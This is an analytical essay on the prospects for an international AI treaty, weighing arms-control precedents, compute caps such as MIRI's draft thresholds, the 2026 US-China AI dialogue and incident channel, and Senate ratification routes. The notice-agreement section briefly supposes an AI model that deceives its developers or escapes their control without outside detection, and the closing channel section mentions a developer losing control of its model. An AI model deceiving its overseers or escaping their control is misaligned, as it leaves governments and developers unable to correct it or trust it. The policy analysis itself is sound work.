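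Missiles are a useful test because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested military missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States wanted inspections to enforce a freeze on missiles, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in silos and the space rockets looked visibly different. The Americans stopped asking for inspectors, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites, and the satellites and the visible differences probably both helped.

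Space technology, by contrast, was hard to cover with a narrow ban. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found that disputes like this had stalled the anti-satellite talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although Bennett blames the invasion for ending them.

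The one agreement among the five hardest cases is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because states could not make it verifiable. That is partly fair, but if both a missing treaty and a signed one support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A simpler explanation for the convention is that American officials thought they were giving up little. The later attempt to add checks did run into the trouble the theory predicts. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States rejected a proposed method because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

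Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the group of technologies that are hardest to control and expect the problems to be insurmountable. Military and civilian AI look alike from outside, and both will soon be built into a wide range of technologies. But their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, which AI resembles at least as much as it resembles a drone.

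Coe and Vaynman's argument concerns limits on military AI, which can only be checked by telling military systems apart from civilian ones. A limit on all AI systems above a certain size doesn't require that distinction. They point out in a footnote that the great powers could have made a ban on tanks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, though those countries would then have had to give up their cars and lorries. A limit on AI development would likewise be easier to check than a limit on military AI, but countries would have to give up civilian systems too.

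### Warnings and promises about use

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI rather than whether they have it. Other states can observe an action, but only after the damage is done.

A notice agreement forbids no activity, but a state can still fail to give notice. Swedish detectors exposed the Chernobyl accident by picking up its fallout, but an AI model that deceived its developers or escaped their control would leave no fallout for other countries to detect. Other states might learn of it only from a whistleblower or a spy, so a government could reasonably expect to keep it secret. The agreement would also need to define an incident clearly, because laboratories might disagree about whether the same behaviour is a dangerous failure or an ordinary bug.

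Bans on use can be very narrow and still impossible to check. "A human must decide to launch a nuclear weapon" is a clear rule. But a launch system that obeys it may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software on a country's most secret network, and no government would let a rival read them. States may still sign such a promise because they give up little by keeping it, which also gives them little reason to cheat.

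A rule against drones that choose their own targets has the same weakness, and armies would be more tempted to break it. A drone that needs a pilot's approval before it fires looks exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could change one into the other with a software update. Investigators might find evidence of a violation afterwards, for example if a drone kept attacking while its radio link was jammed.

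### What a development limit would count

Researchers have already proposed numerical limits on AI development. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI will escape human control. The proposal sets compute thresholds, counted in operations (single calculations) and written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

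| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in a declared facility, open to inspection |

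The cap of 10^24 operations is low, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because anyone who stays below it would take a very long time to exceed the training limit. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

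Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and list them in a register, which they would update every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Developers would submit their code and data before any training in the monitored range, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.

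*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder approach. Above a threshold, auditors from a network of national AI safety institutes would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. This would let useful development continue, but it relies on judgement rather than counting, and two governments can agree more easily on whether a data centre holds 10,000 chips than on whether a model is too dangerous. The paper concedes that the science of testing AI models is immature, and quotes Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

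Their review of earlier proposals also found little agreement on the threshold. Suggestions for international rules range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and an American executive order under President Biden used 10^26 for reporting.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, starts from a cap like MIRI's and recommends keeping it for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions are hard to choose, because one that is easy to verify, such as a date, is a poor measure of safety. The paper also recommends letting a state leave on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. If an outsider started to catch up, the members could then respond before it finished building.

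### How a fixed cap loosens

Training also becomes more efficient. The MIRI draft cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 operations would take a ninth as many two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^24.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
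|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 |

A cap of 10^24 operations would therefore block this ability for about two years and one month. After a little more than six years, developers could reach it with 10^22 operations, which would take a week on $500,000 worth of chips. That is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. To keep blocking the ability, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

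The threefold rate is a past average and could change. A cap might slow it by preventing large experiments, or AI systems that do research might speed it up. Single inventions also cause jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Negotiators can plan for some of this. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto the change. An earlier proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. But each time they lowered it, they would forbid something that was legal the year before, so they would have to reopen the hardest part of the negotiation.

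MIRI also proposes restricting research into better training methods, but the scope of that restriction is not narrow. A ban on training models with more than 10^24 operations covers a specific activity, while a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence would need a committee to interpret it. The test ban avoided this problem by leaving out tests that were hard to detect, and the weapons laboratories moved their work underground. If an AI treaty leaves out research for the same reason, developers will put their effort into research.

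### Chips, data centres and software

The best argument that a development limit can be checked is that chips are physical objects. Leading developers need thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Large data centres, like interwar battleships and unlike biological weapons, are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies probably already know where most of them are.

Data centres differ from battleships in two ways. A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice and respond, while the fastest data centres take months. A battleship also had only one use, whereas a data centre may be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and the building looks the same either way. An American official made a similar point about nuclear plants in 1967: satellites could often find them, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine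 without inspection."

States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. A large data centre, however, may hold company secrets, private data and military work. To limit what inspectors see, the MIRI draft would have governments keep AI chips apart from other computers and would forbid inspectors to take data away. Ideally, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would also report only what kind of work the chips were doing, much like the sensor at the missile factory. Engineers haven't finished building these mechanisms, and whether they can is probably the most important technical question about verifying a limit.

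A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is easier to break in secret. At half their peak speed, about 640 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a year, and they would cost around $20 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10^26 operations would take ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. The scientists in Geneva had the same difficulty with small underground explosions, which were harder to detect than large ones.

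Software is much harder to count than chips. Anyone can copy a trained model onto a few disks, and many are already public. A better training method can be a page of mathematics or an idea in someone's head. MIRI's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. That is few enough to list, but a state could cheat by giving some of them other job titles.

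Checking chips can therefore work for a time, and how long depends mainly on how fast software improves. MIRI similarly warns in its draft that if software efficiency keeps rising at its past rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and watching data centres would no longer be enough.

### Leaving the details for later

People who favour a treaty often reply that negotiators needn't solve all this first. The MIRI draft calls its numbers guesses and leaves much of the detail to annexes. It cites the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left each country to work out the exact inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency afterwards.

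The precedent is real, but the states that had to accept those inspections had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require the superpowers to let inspectors into their weapons plants. When rivals have to inspect each other, postponing decisions about verification has gone badly. In the test-ban talks, Soviet negotiators argued that the treaty should come first and verification afterwards. The Americans refused, and the talks dragged on for years. In the INF talks, arguments about inspections delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled almost everything else.

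Negotiators can probably decide a number later if they have agreed on who may change it and how. An annex could set the cap on operations, the size of a cluster or the list of approved methods. But the United States and China would have to decide before signing whether to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

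## The consent of the major powers

Only the American and Chinese governments can decide whether to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and if either refused, no number of other signatures would make up for it. The fifth condition is the consent of the major powers. These are more usefully defined as the states that could defeat a given agreement by staying out than as a fixed list of strong countries. A state can do that if its absence would leave most of the harm in place, or would put the members at such a disadvantage that they stopped complying.

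Which countries' consent a treaty needs depends on its subject. For CFCs, it was the few countries whose companies made them. For pollution from ships, it includes Panama and Liberia, because many owners register their ships there, so the main convention could not take effect until its members had half of the world's merchant tonnage. France and China were major powers in the ordinary sense, but they could not defeat the 1963 test ban by refusing to join it. They kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but in all those years the two together exploded fewer devices there than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1962 alone.

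### The Ottawa process

Talks on landmines began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as booby traps. The convention works by consensus, so any state could block a decision. Between September 1995 and May 1996 its members revised their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. The new rules required mines to be detectable, and to destroy themselves if armies left them outside marked and guarded fields. States could take up to nine years to comply with some of these requirements.

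Governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel landmines started meeting separately. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and about fifty came as full participants, with two dozen others observing. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Axworthy, invited everyone to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. He had told very few people beforehand, and several friendly governments were annoyed.

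Austria wrote a draft of the Mine Ban Treaty. Officials discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, met in Bonn in April to talk about compliance, and gathered in Brussels in June, where 97 states signed a declaration that they would finish the text in Oslo in September. Only states that endorsed the declaration could take full part in Oslo. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so a government that disliked a total ban could argue against it but not veto it.

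In January 1997 the Clinton administration initially proposed negotiating a ban on anti-personnel mines in the Conference on Disarmament, because Russia and China were members. That body did not begin negotiations that year. In August the United States decided to join the Oslo negotiations. It demanded an exception for Korea, a definition that would permit the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years for some obligations, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The Oslo conference gave the Americans an extra day to find support for these demands. They failed, and on 17 September Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Delegates adopted the text the next day.

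In 1997 diplomats took up landmines in two forums, one that needed Russian and Chinese consent and one that did not, and only the second produced a treaty. This is good evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty was fast because it went ahead without the major powers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the states in Oslo had chosen to be there and most already wanted a ban.

Negotiators concluded the Mine Ban Treaty quickly by going ahead without China and Russia. India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out. The first *Landmine Monitor*, which campaigners published in 1999, estimated that China held about 110 million anti-personnel mines and Russia 60 to 70 million, out of more than 250 million worldwide.

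### The nuclear ban of 2017

Campaigners against nuclear weapons copied the method. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted to open negotiations on a ban. Talks began on 27 March 2017, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons 102 days later, on 7 July. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The talks took less than a third of the time between Axworthy's challenge and the Oslo text. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

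All nine states with nuclear weapons boycotted the talks. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. None of the parties had warheads to give up. The nine nuclear-armed states now have about as many warheads available for military use as they had when the treaty took effect.

Supporters say the treaty works slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful, as the landmine campaign did with landmines. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that help make nuclear weapons, and the treaty commits its members to help victims of nuclear testing. These gains are real but small compared with the treaty's purpose. The 2017 treaty also shows that speed means little by itself, because the simplest way to get a quick treaty is to leave out the states that would have to change.

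### When a treaty works without the main holders

The landmine ban did more than the nuclear ban, although the biggest holders stayed out of both. One reason is that the mines killing people were in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, whose governments joined and received money for clearance. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars raised them again. The American stockpile hurt few people in those years because the United States had hardly used its mines since 1991. The United States had also stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause that.

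A ban can also influence countries that don't join it. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, yet Textron, the last American company making them, stopped production in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. But in 2023 the American government sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine. Disapproval seems to restrain outsiders only until they need the weapon again. The landmine ban also failed on Russia's borders when the need returned.

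How much a treaty achieves without a major power also depends on the type of harm. Each mine that a member destroys makes the world a little safer whatever Russia does, and each atmospheric test avoided meant less fallout. With other dangers, a single holdout may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose three countries each run an AI programme with an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is about 27%. If two of them stop, it falls to 10%, but those two have given up the benefits, still face the remaining risk, and have given the third the lead, so they will probably restart before long.

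### Who could defeat an AI agreement

A limit on frontier AI would need the consent of only a few states. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the leading chips, South Korean companies make most of the memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all depend on the United States for much of their security. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, they could refuse chips to any country that stayed out, which would be a stronger version of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

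A stricter limit on training compute requires the consent of more states. Many governments, companies and rich individuals could afford the roughly $20 million of chips needed for a year-long run of 10^25 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would need about $2 billion of chips, which few could buy unnoticed. A cap low enough to be safe for many years may therefore need the cooperation of dozens of states, while a cap that the United States and China could enforce almost alone would leave a great deal of AI training legal. Better training methods also increase the number of states whose consent is needed, because they let more countries reach a given ability.

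Having only two indispensable states makes bargaining simpler, but it also rules out the Ottawa method. If Canada, Norway and 120 other countries agreed to cap the training of AI models, most of them would be promising not to do something they weren't already doing, as with the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. Middle powers have some leverage. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market, and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chipmaking machines. But using that leverage to stop American companies from training models in America would mean a confrontation with an ally, which none of the governments that led the landmine treaty had to risk.

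Agreements on use depend on different states. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions depends on the nine nuclear-armed states, though a promise between any two of them is worth having. An agreement on drones that choose their own targets depends on the states that build them, including Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and Iran. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on such weapons, with Russia among the three against. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the same consensus rule that prevented a landmine ban. A rule on autonomous weapons would therefore need more governments to agree than a cap on frontier AI would, even though it sounds more modest. A notice agreement needs the fewest, since two states can start one and others can join later.

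### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise is clear but not binding, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. It also required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to give AI control of that decision.

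The dialogue then stopped for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found the promise of the new channels uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The talks took place as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

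Xi then came to Washington, where he called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). At the end of the visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Each published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. They match almost word for word, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term.

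The channel's purpose matters more than its name, but neither version explains it. It is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). That would be a workable start, but each government would decide for itself what threatens its security, and the most useful warning would often concern a failure that threatens the other side. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

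On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover the sharing of testing methods and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So the channel had not yet been set up seven weeks after the announcement.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview, in which Bessent seems to have given more than one version of the rule. One was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Another was that "no major military operation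 should be launched without a human being involved".

The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target. The second would not if a person had ordered the operation, which seems to have been true of every major operation in recent history. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in an hour would also count as "involved", a weaker standard than the Lima wording on nuclear weapons, under which humans were to control the decision.

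The Chinese account differs again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control at all times. The report does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include them, so the accounts do not contradict each other, but Beijing has not publicly endorsed what Bessent described. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

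Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping a human involved in major operations had nothing to do with competition.

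Bessent is probably right about that, and it shows how limited the understanding is. A state can promise human involvement without slowing its race. A development limit would directly affect the race, and a government that expects to win has little reason to accept one. From Beijing's point of view, the chip rules already limit development, but only in China. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for a limit on both countries, though that offer may be losing value. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they are allowed to buy, as they try to build their own supply, although he thought they were many years behind.

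### Everyone else

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

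The Paris Call looks a little like the early Ottawa process, with Canada again in a group of willing middle powers, but it differs in involving companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can report their own incidents and give testers access without waiting for Washington, so on these points their signatures may matter more than those of many governments. But they can't promise to stop training stronger models while Google and Meta carry on, or at least not without seriously harming themselves.

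In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can make rules. In November 2026, António Guterres went much further and called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. That deadline is not absurd, since governments have negotiated some treaties in months, but Guterres can't convene the two governments that matter against their will.

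The United States and China disagree about the UN's role. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that month that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States also planned to press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed robust regulation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

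It is not clear that China would accept a limit on AI development even if the United States did. Beijing risks little by supporting a UN framework as long as Washington is certain to refuse it, and Xi's public statements call for human control and coordination on safety, not for a cap on training. An American president could test whether China would agree by offering a specific limit on both countries.

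Trump and Xi's next meeting, their fourth this year, is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). They already have tariffs and the trade truce to discuss there.

By early December 2026 the record looked like this.

| Step | Who | Kind of agreement | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, November 2024 | United States, China | Use ban | Same promise in both governments' accounts, not binding |
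| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | Notice agreement | Near-identical statements, "incident" undefined |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Notice, plus voluntary testing | Published, not binding |
| Humans in major military action, 19 November 2026 | United States, China | Use ban | Bessent's description, with no Chinese equivalent |
| One-year call, 23 November 2026 | UN secretary-general | Undecided | A proposal |
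| Cap on AI development | Nobody | Development limit | Drafts by researchers |

On the most ambitious measures, states have moved quickly only in issuing statements. The notice and use agreements require them to change little, and no government has opened talks on a development limit.

### Two thirds of the Senate

Even an American president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

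The Senate can approve treaties quickly. It approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 seven weeks after the signing, and later approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. But in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after Clinton signed it. The president's party seems to matter as well. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, could not get a missile treaty past the Senate's sceptics in 1979. Ronald Reagan, a Republican known for his hard line on Moscow, won over nearly all of them in 1988. If Trump wanted a limit on AI, he might find it easier to get through the Senate than a Democrat would.

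Presidents have several ways around the two-thirds rule.

| Route | What it needs | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | The 1972 interim limit on long-range missiles | Can still fail in either house |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The 1963 line between Washington and Moscow | The next president can leave |
| Political commitment | The president alone | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Not binding in law |
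| Matching unilateral steps | An announcement by each side | Cuts to short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 | Usually no inspections |

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. The two governments removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or a Senate vote. They could move quickly because both wanted the weapons gone, especially as the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose track of its own. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its cuts, which was hard to verify without inspections.

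These routes suit some of the three kinds of AI agreement better than others. A president can set up an incident channel alone, as Kennedy did with the line to Moscow. A promise about military use could also be a political commitment, though a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". A limit on AI development would bind private companies, so Congress would probably have to legislate whichever route the president chose, and the companies would have time to lobby both houses.

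China would have reason to ask for a treaty ratified by the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement without ratification, and Trump withdrew from the first in 2018 and from the second twice. If Chinese leaders stopped their own programme in return for one president's signature, the next president could withdraw in the same way. A treaty ratified with 67 votes isn't permanent either, as the INF Treaty shows, but it would have had support from both Republicans and Democrats at the time.

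### Is a channel a first step?

People who welcome the incident channel see it as a beginning. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and agreed on the test ban weeks later. The Vienna Convention on ozone set no limits, but it gave governments a framework for the Montreal Protocol. Officials who exchange testing methods have to agree on what they are testing for, and a limit on AI would need the same definitions. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, said that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

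The opposite view is that a channel replaces limits, because leaders can point to it when voters are worried and the pressure for anything stricter goes away. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within months to warn each other of accidents but took eight more years to agree on reactor safety. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their ships at sea. It worked well enough that both navies kept it through the rest of the Cold War, but it never led to naval limits. Kratsios's remark suggests that the White House wants this outcome and accepts talks because it expects them to go no further.

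Channels also fail for reasons unrelated to limits. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US secretary of defence. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If one side closes channels in protest, they are least likely to be open during a dispute, when the two countries most need them.

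The precedents on each side differ mainly in what governments already wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been seeking a test ban before they installed the hotline, and in 1985 several governments were already pressing for limits on CFCs. The navies were not seeking limits. A channel seems to speed up a limit that leaders want and to do little when they don't. If so, the incident channel deserves neither much hope nor much blame. It could still change what leaders want by letting them learn about failures in each other's systems that they would otherwise have dismissed as propaganda. For that, the two governments would have to define an incident to include a developer losing control of its own model, even when nobody outside the company has noticed.

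## Whether the five conditions separate fast treaties from slow ones

The case against a quick AI treaty depends on the premise that treaties lacking the five conditions were rarely fast. Testing that premise requires examining slow and failed agreements as well as fast ones.

The table below lists six fast agreements, followed by five slow or failed ones. "Yes" means that a condition held while governments were negotiating, "No" means that it did not, and "?" means that there is good evidence on both sides. In the last column, each "Yes" counts as one point and each "?" as half a point.

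| Agreement | Formal talks | Substitutes | Visible shock | Low military value | Narrow and checkable | Major powers consent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 11 days | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | 4.5 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Under 2 years | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | 3.5 |
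| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 11 months | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | 2 |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 102 days | No | No | No | ? | No | 0.5 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Failed | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 8 years | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | 3.5 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Under 3 years, not in force | ? | No | ? | Yes | No | 2 |
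| Autonomous weapons | 12 years, no treaty | ? | No | No | No | No | 0.5 |

The Early Notification Convention gets a point for substitutes because it banned nothing and so needed no substitutes. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to give an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Hatz attributes its failure to Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and governments' unwillingness to give up control.

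No fast agreement clearly meets all five conditions. The fast agreements average 3.1 points and the slow ones 2.1, so the conditions are associated with speed, but the two groups overlap a great deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention took eight years and has as many points as the ban on blinding lasers. The nuclear ban treaty and the autonomous weapons talks have the lowest score, although the nuclear ban was among the quickest treaties and the autonomous weapons talks have produced no treaty after twelve years. A limit on AI development would also get about half a point, because governments could check compliance with a cap for a time.

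Low military value separates the groups best, with 4 points out of 6 for the fast agreements and 1.5 out of 5 for the slow ones. Narrow scope and major-power consent do a little worse, each with 4 out of 6 against 2 out of 5. Substitutes (4 out of 6 against 3 out of 5) and shocks (2.5 out of 6 against 2 out of 5) hardly separate them.

A pessimist can object that the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons should not count, because they left out the main holders of those weapons and an AI limit that did the same would be useless. This is a good objection. Without those two treaties, the fast average rises to 4, partly because the objection keeps only fast agreements that had the major powers' consent, which is one of the five conditions. On the other four conditions, the remaining fast agreements average 3 points and the slow ones 1.7. The pessimist's premise is therefore better supported for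 agreements that bind the states that matter, but the evidence for it is four treaties.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed despite conditions that would usually be expected to prevent a treaty, and Bennett's interviewees called its existence "nothing short of a miracle". Bennett finds that having both military and civilian uses has perhaps the strongest link with failure of any factor, and the ingredients of chemical weapons have many civilian uses. One chemical used to make mustard gas is also used in ballpoint pen ink. Many countries had chemical weapons, and the convention required them to destroy them all by a deadline. It also set up a permanent organisation to inspect military sites and civilian chemical plants.

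The inspections work because the drafters limited what inspectors could learn. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and inspectors visit them routinely. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but the host may cover up equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman's model calls for this kind of restraint. Negotiators also consulted chemical industry associations at length, which Bennett says is unusual in arms control.

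Bennett attributes the convention to its circumstances. Several powerful countries pushed for it at once, and the talks ended in the early 1990s, the best period arms control has had. The Geneva Protocol had banned the use of poison gas in 1925, and the weapons were unusually repellent. No government sponsors a limit on AI development, the current period is not receptive to one, and there is no seventy-year-old rule to build on.

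The convention's timing is harder to explain with the five conditions. From 1984, when the formal talks began, to 1992, when they ended, armies' alternatives to gas stayed the same, gas became no more useful, and its ingredients remained just as common in civilian industry. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of people in March 1988, but governments took more than four years after that to agree on a text. The superpowers' positions did change. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. In May 1991 President Bush gave up the American demands to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate with gas, and negotiators finished sixteen months later.

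So negotiations over the same technology first stalled and then succeeded. Counting the technology's features in 1984 could not have helped anyone predict which year the talks would succeed, but it might have helped them predict, correctly, that the talks would be hard.

Ratification was slow too. Governments took almost four years to supply the 65 ratifications the convention required. Bennett, who puts the requirement at 60, says this was about two years longer than people expected. Bennett doesn't think the delay did any harm, since treaties with strong verification are more burdensome to join and states naturally join them more slowly.

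### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

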